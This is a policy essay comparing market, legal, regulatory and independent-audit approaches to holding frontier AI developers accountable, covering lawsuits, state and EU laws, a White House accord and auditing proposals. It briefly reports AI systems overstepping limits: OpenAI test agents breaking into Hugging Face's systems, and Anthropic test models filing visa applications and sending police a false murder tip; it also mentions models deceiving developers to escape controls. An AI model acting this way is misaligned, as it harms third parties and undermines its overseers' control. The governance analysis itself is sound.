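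A private company can withhold most of this information. American law requires a company to report publicly once it has enough shareholders, regardless of how many people its products affect. The original threshold was 500 shareholders and $1 million in assets. Since 2012 it has been $10 million in assets and either 2,000 registered shareholders or 500 who are not accredited investors (a category for wealthy or professional buyers). Most shares held by employees do not count. As dornamoini points out, a developer with 200 institutional shareholders, a $500 billion valuation and a million business customers could stay below the threshold. Its accounts, its board's arrangements and its deals with major shareholders could remain secret.

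dornamoini would add triggers based on valuation, revenue or a similar measure of size. This fits the market view well because it needs no new agency, and a company could publish reports without listing its shares. It would have mattered most for OpenAI, which by mid-2026 had filed only a confidential draft prospectus, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). But dornamoini is clear that securities law is the wrong tool for AI safety. The reform would let outsiders see a developer's finances and governance, and they would still have to rely on other institutions to judge its models.

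### Taking developers to court

Courts meet every part of Bovens's definition of accountability, and OpenAI is the main test case. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), on the website Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gives an unofficial count of about 80 lawsuits against OpenAI over alleged harm, including those by states, as well as 29 over copyright.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The state accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). It wants damages and an end to these practices. Florida prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation after reading chats between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in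 April 2025.

In September, a federal judge sent the Florida civil suit against OpenAI and Altman back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida's attorney general asked for an order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

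Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but each filed in its own courts, so nine state courts, including Florida's, will consider many of the same claims in parallel. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that OpenAI deceived people by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents, the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

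OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children, will keep improving them, and wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all the incidents may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of the new safeguards do not work as intended.

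Private plaintiffs have brought most of the cases. In the same week that the eight states sued, a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action over children's data, and four more people or families sued in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of these plaintiffs, says one case concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Many of the group's earlier cases are now part of one coordinated proceeding in California.

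OpenAI's defences are clearest in the private suits over the Florida State shooting. It argues that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information from the chatbot, and that ChatGPT is not a product, so the law on defective products does not apply, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In another filing, it said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also invoked the constitutional right to free speech, a defence that one victim's widow has asked the court to reject. If judges accept these arguments, liability will be a much weaker check than the market view depends on.

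Lawsuits against technology companies can work. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over social media and children, and promised stronger safety measures. But the states sued Meta over products that many people had already used and been harmed by. Courts are slower to help when the danger is from a model that nobody outside the company has used, or is an accident that has not happened yet.

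The legal theory also has the awkward side effect of encouraging companies to claim less about safety, since a company loses a deception case for claiming more safety than it delivered. OpenAI may have claimed less for this reason in the safety framework that carries legal penalties.

Besides honest advertising, some of the states suing OpenAI want judges to restrict self-improving AI models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge who agreed would be deciding what counts as proof of alignment, as a licensing agency would, but without the agency's technical staff and for only one company. Relying on general law therefore does not guarantee that the state stays out of research decisions.

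### When damages and insurance run out

In theory, liability makes a company take outsiders' losses into account. If it has to pay for the damage it causes, it will take any precaution that costs less than the damage prevented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said there will be "no liability shield" for AI companies, which keeps this incentive in place.

The incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If the company can lose at most $200 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected loss is $2 billion. A precaution that costs $5 billion and removes the danger would be worth it for society, but not for the company.

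Insurance could narrow this gap, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents has reason to inspect its clients and charge careless ones more. But Anthropic tells investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Insurers may still improve developers' handling of smaller risks, such as leaked data or faulty code.

### How competition punishes restraint

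The main objection to the market view is that customers and investors do not pay for harm to outsiders, so a developer that slows down to prevent such harm loses business to one that does not. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers, and only their ranking matters to the basic result.

Two developers share a market worth 10. They split it evenly if they go at the same pace, but one that races while the other slows takes 8 of the 10. Each developer that races also causes expected harm of 8. Outsiders bear 4 of this, and each developer bears 2, because an accident damages trust in both.

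| Illustrative payoffs | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A 5, B 5, outsiders 0 | A 0, B 6, outsiders −4 |
| **A races** | A 6, B 0, outsiders −4 | A 1, B 1, outsiders −8 |

If B slows, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by slowing, and outsiders lose 8. This can happen even if neither developer is reckless, and a more careful chief executive at A would only lose the market to B.

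Liability could change the result. If courts made a racing developer pay more than a quarter of the harm it caused to outsiders, slowing would become its better choice whatever the other developer did. So the example is not an argument against relying on courts if they can make developers pay that much. The example also leaves out what customers lose when useful products arrive later. If that loss exceeded 16, racing would be better overall, and the strongest supporters of competition tend to think the loss is large.

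### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026 the heads of several developers described a similar situation. Amodei wrote that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. Altman agreed, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right, though the details needed work. Rosenbacke and colleagues believe them and argue, much as Anthropic's safety policy does, that a company pausing alone could fall behind without making the world safer. Amodei thinks even joint restraint has limits, because democracies feel they must stay ahead of China, and he considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely.

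Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it insists that the rest of the slowdown cover the whole industry. In June, two of its staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, had similarly written that Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

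Companies' calls for a joint slowdown warrant a little scepticism. A company that makes one need not do anything until the others agree, and a joint slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead. OpenAI also showed in August that a developer can slow its training alone, although it restarted its largest run after ten days. Nobody has tested whether a leading company could sustain a pause of several months.

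OpenAI made a more definite proposal on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman, another of its founders, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

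Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, so a company could respect the limit while its models became far more capable.

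This disagreement about measurement affects whether any agreement could hold. In the example above, a developer that secretly races while its rival keeps to the agreement gets 6 instead of 5. Without a measure that both trust, the rival might not find out in time and would have reason to race as well.

### Competition law and agreed restraint

An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. US competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers would pay more or get worse products. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business), alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow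 waiver so that the companies could hold safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

The suit has an obvious weakness, since people can say publicly that the pace is too fast without agreeing to do anything about it. But the subscribers' suspicion is reasonable. In the example, an agreement raises each developer's payoff from 1 to 5, so the companies would have a motive to call for one even if the danger to outsiders were exaggerated. Subscribers would wait longer for better models. Nonsubscribers who might be harmed by racing are not represented in the case.

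The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That seems about right for safety talks, since a general exemption would invite abuse. Regulators could explain when developers may exchange test results or adopt common tests, while forbidding deals on prices or release dates.

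On present evidence, competition law protects the public from a self-serving slowdown more clearly than it blocks a useful one. The subscribers had already sued when OpenAI made its proposal and Anthropic answered it, so the suit did not end the discussion. But a binding limit on capabilities is closer to a restriction on output than a common test is, and companies will probably want more than guidance before they agree to such a limit. A legislature could solve the legal problem by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a law have not made a deal with each other. Public officials would then decide how fast developers may go, which is the power that defenders of the market most want to keep from them.

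## The case for public authority over developers

Supporters of public authority, unlike defenders of the market, think officials should decide how fast developers may go, because a training run or a release can harm people who never agreed to the risk. They add that companies do not pay for most of that harm, and that only a law can bind every developer at once.

### Who may accept a risk for everybody

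Altman said in October 2026 that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and the freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected him to make that choice. An engineer can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but knowing how the model works does not entitle anyone to decide for other people whether a 1% chance of that is worth taking for faster medical research.

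Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, has argued for public authority over AI developers in a series of articles. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he writes that "power does not regulate itself" and describes a choice between rules written by those who hold the power and rules written by institutions answerable to the public. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar point at the G7 summit in June 2026, telling heads of government, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

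This argument doesn't justify everything a government does to a developer. Austin criticizes the Trump administration as strongly as the companies, because it too makes decisions in private meetings. In September, Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against developers if they tried to slow down. An official who pressures a company in private has no better public mandate on the question at issue than the company's chief executive does. The legitimacy argument therefore best supports rules that a legislature has debated and passed, and that a company can challenge in court. Even then, only Californians elect California's legislators, though people in other countries also bear the risk.

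### What the polls measure

Most Americans seem to want more AI regulation than they have. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Austin gives the percentages without the sample sizes or the full questions.

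An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that 80% of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. Gallup got the same figure in spring 2025 when it asked just over 3,000 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI quickly with fewer rules.

With majorities this large, the wording of the questions matters more than sampling error. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which people may want for other reasons. The question about a pause combined AI development with data centres, so someone worried about electricity bills could say yes without having a view on AI. "Independent" standards need not come from the government, so the 86% could include many people who would rather trust outside experts than officials. The polls are good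 evidence that people would accept slower progress in return for more safety, but little evidence of who they think should have the final say or how much delay they would accept.

### Harm without a price, and rivals without a rule

A company that can lose at most $200 billion has too little reason to prevent a trillion-dollar accident, and insurers may not be able to cover the difference. A public authority can require precautions anyway, before anyone has been hurt.

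The Lawfare article treats AI risk as a collective action problem, like the earlier example of two developers sharing a market worth 10, in which each gained 1 by racing whether or not the other slowed down. An authority can remove that gain with a penalty. If q is the chance of catching a developer that races and F is the fine, slowing becomes the better choice for both when

qF > 1

If the authority catches half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 2, which is a fifth of the whole market. Both developers then slow down without having to trust each other's promises. Each earns 5 instead of 1, and outsiders lose nothing.

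A national rule doesn't bind developers in countries without it. If a Chinese company can race without penalty, American companies that slow down lose customers to it. A jurisdiction with a large market can close part of this gap by applying its rules to everyone who sells there, as the European Union does. Brookings points to two international bodies whose standards have force. Countries that ignore the Financial Action Task Force's rules on money laundering risk being blacklisted, and national regulators enforce the capital requirements that the Basel Committee sets for banks. Both bodies rely on governments wanting to belong to the same financial system, and China and the United States may not want as much from each other in AI.

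### The aviation model

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed request for public authority by a developer's chief executive. Anthropic had previously asked for transparency laws, arguing that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. Amodei now thinks the risks have arrived, citing the hacking abilities of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. He wants AI regulation to resemble that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it.

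Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents.

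Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he does not specify them in the essay. He also worries that neither governments nor companies can be trusted with very powerful AI on their own, and wants checks on both. If AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, he expects that stricter rules will be needed.

The proposal is narrower than what Wheeler and Austin want. It gives the public a veto over four dangers and leaves developers to decide almost everything else, including what to study and publish. The exception is automated research. Anthropic's business plan depends on AI systems that help build their successors, so a regulator who judges that ability will have some influence over the company's research.

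A more important weakness of the aviation comparison is that a model can do damage before release, whereas an aircraft in its hangar can't hurt passengers. OpenAI's agents did such damage when they broke into Hugging Face's systems, and a regulator who checks only finished products would have missed it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that developers often use their most capable models internally first, and that these uses are among the least regulated. Any testing law modelled on the FAA would need to cover these internal uses too.

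### State and European laws

California and the European Union already impose legal duties on frontier developers, and New York will soon do the same. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025.

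| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties falling on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, on much the same definition | Anyone offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties if it poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
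| What they must disclose | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and critical safety incidents | A safety framework and safety incidents | Technical documentation, plus serious incidents for models with systemic risk |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |
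| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework and then penalises it for breaking that framework. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the revised version, with reasons, within 30 days. This makes developers' promises more binding without dictating what they promise, though it also gives them a reason to promise less. Developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, so the law applies even before a model is released.

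But its definition of a critical incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophe also counts, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls can also count, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in tests, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

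The RAISE Act was stricter when New York's legislature passed it. According to the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, that version had mandatory safety duties and penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then replaced most of the text with language close to California's, while an industry-funded political group ran advertisements against one of the bill's sponsors. The final version kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum penalty to $3 million. A Hoover Institution paper lists the RAISE Act among the laws that took effect in 2026, although the amended version gives developers until 1 January 2027 to comply.

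The EU's law goes furthest. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, keep them secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, but the law applies to all of them. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Neither state can do that under its law. But Mehta notes that the EU's rules still largely exclude tools a developer builds purely for internal use.

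None of these laws appears to have produced a public fine by early December 2026, when the Commission had held the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for only four months. It is too early to judge the laws by their enforcement, but the penalties can be compared with the companies' income. At its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes and New York's maximum fine in less than half an hour. At the same rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion. A state fine might embarrass a developer, which may matter to a company that sells itself on safety, but the money alone would not make anyone postpone a profitable release.

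All three laws use computing power to decide which models they cover. A computing threshold is easy to measure and spares small companies the paperwork, but it becomes outdated quickly. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

### Washington's voluntary arrangement

The federal government has no equivalent law. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025, and in December 2025 he issued an order that tried to override state AI laws. Another order in June 2026 laid some groundwork for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right*, but it did not require the tests. Trump had pulled an earlier draft in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over worries that it would slow American companies in their race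 with China.

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

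Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that laws might make sense later. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The highest forum, in Bovens's terms, is the company's own board. Auditors report serious faults to the directors, and the accord gives the public no right to hear about them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work.

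The voluntary approach came under strain within two weeks. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September.

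Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published the response of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump had announced days earlier. The task force told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, calling this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation". It didn't specify which incidents count, what "immediately" means or what happens to a company that doesn't disclose them. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the directive as the task force's first "action". The group started work on a 120-day clock a week later, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

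Developers would still be unwise to ignore the statement. Andrew Ferguson, who co-chairs the task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The morning after the accord, he revealed that the FTC was already investigating several signatories of the accord. Austin suspects that the administration can approve the cooperation it likes and keep the option of using competition law against cooperation it dislikes, including a joint slowdown. In June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) had described a similar pattern of case-by-case interventions outside formal rulemaking.

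Informal government intervention gives developers their own reason to want legislation. A company can read a statute before it acts and appeal to a court afterwards, but it can do neither when an official privately tells it to change course. A clear law with a limited veto might therefore protect the company's research judgement better than an administration that opposes regulation in principle but intervenes whenever it is alarmed.

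### Bills before Congress

Wheeler counted more than 300 AI bills in Congress by February 2026, but none has become the agreed basis for a law. The boldest proposal with serious backing is a draft from Senate negotiators, which Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws.

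Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their bill in September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Other proposals include the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives and a set of principles from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who wants a federal role in testing. None of these proposals had become law when a draft that Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October.

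Whether federal law should override state laws may be the hardest part to settle. On 16 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and Consumer Reports wrote to the Senate asking for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. It wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could add to. Companies have good reason to prefer a single set of rules, since fifty different tests of the same model would waste a lot of effort. But if Congress overrode the state laws and the administration then left its new power to block models unused, the public would have less protection than before. Congress could avoid this by overriding only those state rules that a working federal rule replaces.

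### Can officials judge a frontier model?

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Governments can't easily fix this by hiring auditors, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for developers. Tech Policy Press's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* warns that enforcement will be weak if only a company's own experts can audit its systems. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, but through voluntary agreements with the companies.

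Expertise is scarce outside government too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. If so, the shortage is a reason to build expertise, and only a weak reason to leave the decision with companies. Anthropic, for example, found its own biological tests hard to interpret.

Officials also don't have to know as much as the people they regulate. A drug regulator makes the company that developed a drug produce evidence about it, hires people who can find flaws in that evidence, and refuses approval if the flaws are too serious. The Cato Institute describes a version for AI in which technical experts in a private organisation test models and a federal agency makes the final decision on whether to block one. It adds that the history of securities regulation suggests this division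 of roles may not stay clear. The agency could come to rely on the private experts so heavily that its decision means little. To prevent that, it would need enough staff of its own to disagree with them.

### Can law keep up?

Wheeler (2026), who wants regulation, writes in *Governing the AI Transition* that legislating during a change of technology is risky because lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today. Amodei has seen the same thing happen with Anthropic's voluntary rules. He says a fixed list of requirements can easily end up with trivial items taking 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are missing. A legislature may take years to correct such a list, while a company can do it in weeks.

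Legislators can avoid some of this by putting the goals and powers in the statute and leaving the technical details to an agency, so that the details could change without a new law. Mehta proposes reviewing the list of reportable incidents at least once a year, with an emergency procedure for new kinds of danger. Bank regulation has worked in a similar way, with the Basel rules revised several times.

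Mehta would also tie safeguards to a measure that moves with the technology. He calls it effective compute-at-risk and defines it for a model m as

ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

where C is the computing power used in training, A is how autonomously the model can act, and R is how many systems and users it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. Take a model with C = 100 and A = 0.8 that its developer keeps in a restricted test, so that R = 0.1. Its score is 8. If the developer then connects it to many of its own systems and R rises to 0.6, the score rises to 48, and the developer has to provide more testing, stronger isolation or an outside audit before going on. No official has to notice the change and draft a new rule, though somebody does have to check that the developer has reported R honestly.

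The scores are estimates, and Mehta hasn't shown that they track danger. He proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, since no US agency can currently require these reports. Still, his design counters the claim that law must be rigid, as does the government's behaviour in 2026. According to an article in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its Fable 5 model after release, then lifted them after informal negotiations. Officials can evidently act quickly, though agreeing on rules for when they should takes longer.

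### A share in the profits or a say in decisions

Some people want the public to own part or all of the developers. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued for public ownership in October 2026, and Sanders had called for a 50% public stake earlier that year. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes offers from the companies themselves. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Altman suggested giving the US government 5% of OpenAI through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) so that Americans could share in the returns. Musk promised every American child a share in SpaceX.

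These offers are about money. They would leave decisions about training and release almost exactly where they are.

| Proposal | Who gets the money | Who gets a say |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 5% fund | Whatever the fund supports | Founders keep their majority of votes |
| Altman's 5% government stake | The American public | Government gains little without special voting rights |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | American children | Musk stays in control |
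| 50% public stake | The public | Government could control the company, depending on its votes |
| Golden share | Nobody new | Government can veto listed decisions |
| Citizens' assembly | Nobody | Randomly chosen citizens make recommendations |

If the shares in Anthropic's fund carried ordinary votes, they would hold about 2.5% of the vote, compared with the founders' 50.1%. The sums per person are also small. In September, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, or roughly $200 for each American. A fund that paid out 4% of its value a year would send each of them about $8 annually. If AI makes the companies many times more valuable, the payments will grow, and they may then matter a great deal to people who have lost their jobs. But a dividend would not protect anyone from a catastrophe, and it may make people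 who fear one a little less willing to support a rule that would reduce their payments.

Full public ownership does give the public a say. The state could see the developer's internal records and order it to stop training, and would not have to satisfy outside investors. But it would take over the conflict of interest, because a government that earned money from each release and wanted the best models for its armed forces would have many of the same reasons to hurry as the present owners. The state would also be regulating itself, so the public would lose a forum that can question the developer from outside. Managers who answered to a minister might also direct research from the centre in the way Polanyi feared.

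A golden share avoids some of these problems. It is a special share that lets a government veto certain decisions without owning much of the company. The US government took one in US Steel in 2025 when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. A golden share in a developer might cover the release of models above some level of danger. It would work much like Amodei's release veto, but as a private arrangement it would bind only that company. It would also give developers less protection than a statute with published standards and a right of appeal.

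Citizens' assemblies give the public a say without giving officials more power. The organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the population, let them question experts over several weekends, and ask them for recommendations. Ireland convened 99 citizens and a chair in 2016 to consider its constitutional ban on abortion, among other subjects. Most of the members favoured removing the ban, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum in 2018. An assembly could consider how much danger is worth accepting for how much benefit, which Altman decided on the world's behalf. It could not judge each new model's test results, which come too often and take specialists to interpret.

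An assembly's recommendations also need someone to act on them. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French assembly on climate change "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them. A developer that convened its own assembly could also weaken or drop its proposals. An assembly would have more influence if a legislature asked it to propose the acceptable level of risk and then had to vote publicly on the proposal. Politicians who rejected the proposal would have to explain why to voters.

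## The case for independent checkers

Once a legislature has decided how much danger is acceptable, somebody must determine whether a particular model exceeds that limit. The developer has the evidence but also a reason to interpret it favourably, and officials may lack the skill to interpret it. Some people would therefore give the job to outside specialists, who would examine the developer's private records, test its claims and publish their conclusions. The developer would still choose its own research.

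Companies already accept independent checks of their accounts. An auditor doesn't tell a company what to sell, but the audit gives investors more reason to believe the company's figures. Whether the same arrangement can work for AI safety depends on how much the checkers can see and whether their objections have consequences.

### What auditors would examine

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want private auditors, some of them businesses and some nonprofits, to verify what developers claim about safety and security. The auditors would also judge each developer's practices against the law, industry best practice and its own policies. Verification alone would not be enough, because a developer that promises little can easily keep its promises.

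Their auditors would look at four kinds of risk. People may misuse a model on purpose, for example in a cyberattack. A model may do harm that nobody intended. Someone may steal the model or its users' data. And widespread use may cause social harm, such as addiction to chatbots.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the whole company, because tests of a finished model can't show who can copy it, how closely staff watch the agents working inside the company, or whether a manager ignored a warning. The auditors would see the inside of the models, the training process, the allocation of computing power and the records of safety decisions, and they would interview staff. They would choose their own tests instead of repeating the company's. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

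Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so Brundage and colleagues grade them by AI Assurance Level (AAL).

| Level | What the audit offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mostly about particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of existing practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
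| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across more of the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Nobody yet knows how to audit a developer well enough to be sure that it isn't deceiving the auditors. Audits at the lower levels are most useful when an honest company has made a mistake or become overconfident, and much less useful when a company is dishonest.

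Some of what auditors need to see could help criminals or competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise records that no outsider may read, although the auditors would then have to trust it. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public would receive a summary or a redacted version.

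Auditors who hold confidential information also become targets for attackers. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety arguments, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach anything sensitive.

An audit of a fast-changing system can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each conclusion and withdrawing the conclusion automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine matters that change slowly, such as governance, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for everyday changes.

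The plan relies on governments even though the auditors would be private. It includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has inspected the auditors of American listed companies since the Enron accounting scandal. A government would approve this overseer's standards, and the overseer could revoke a careless auditor's accreditation. Public agencies could also refuse to buy models from unaudited developers. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, and so have an interest in more auditing. But the plan would put those organisations under supervision that they do not have now.

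### A checker with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues doubt that inspection and reporting are enough, and propose three measures: a named person would be responsible for every consequential decision, an outside supervisor would have the power to stop certain actions, and the time taken to build and to check each model would be published.

For each decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, who decided (including any manager who overrode a warning), whether anyone could still undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. The supervisor would read the full record, and the public would read a summary. The summary would name the person who decided but not the people who objected, so that junior employees could object safely.

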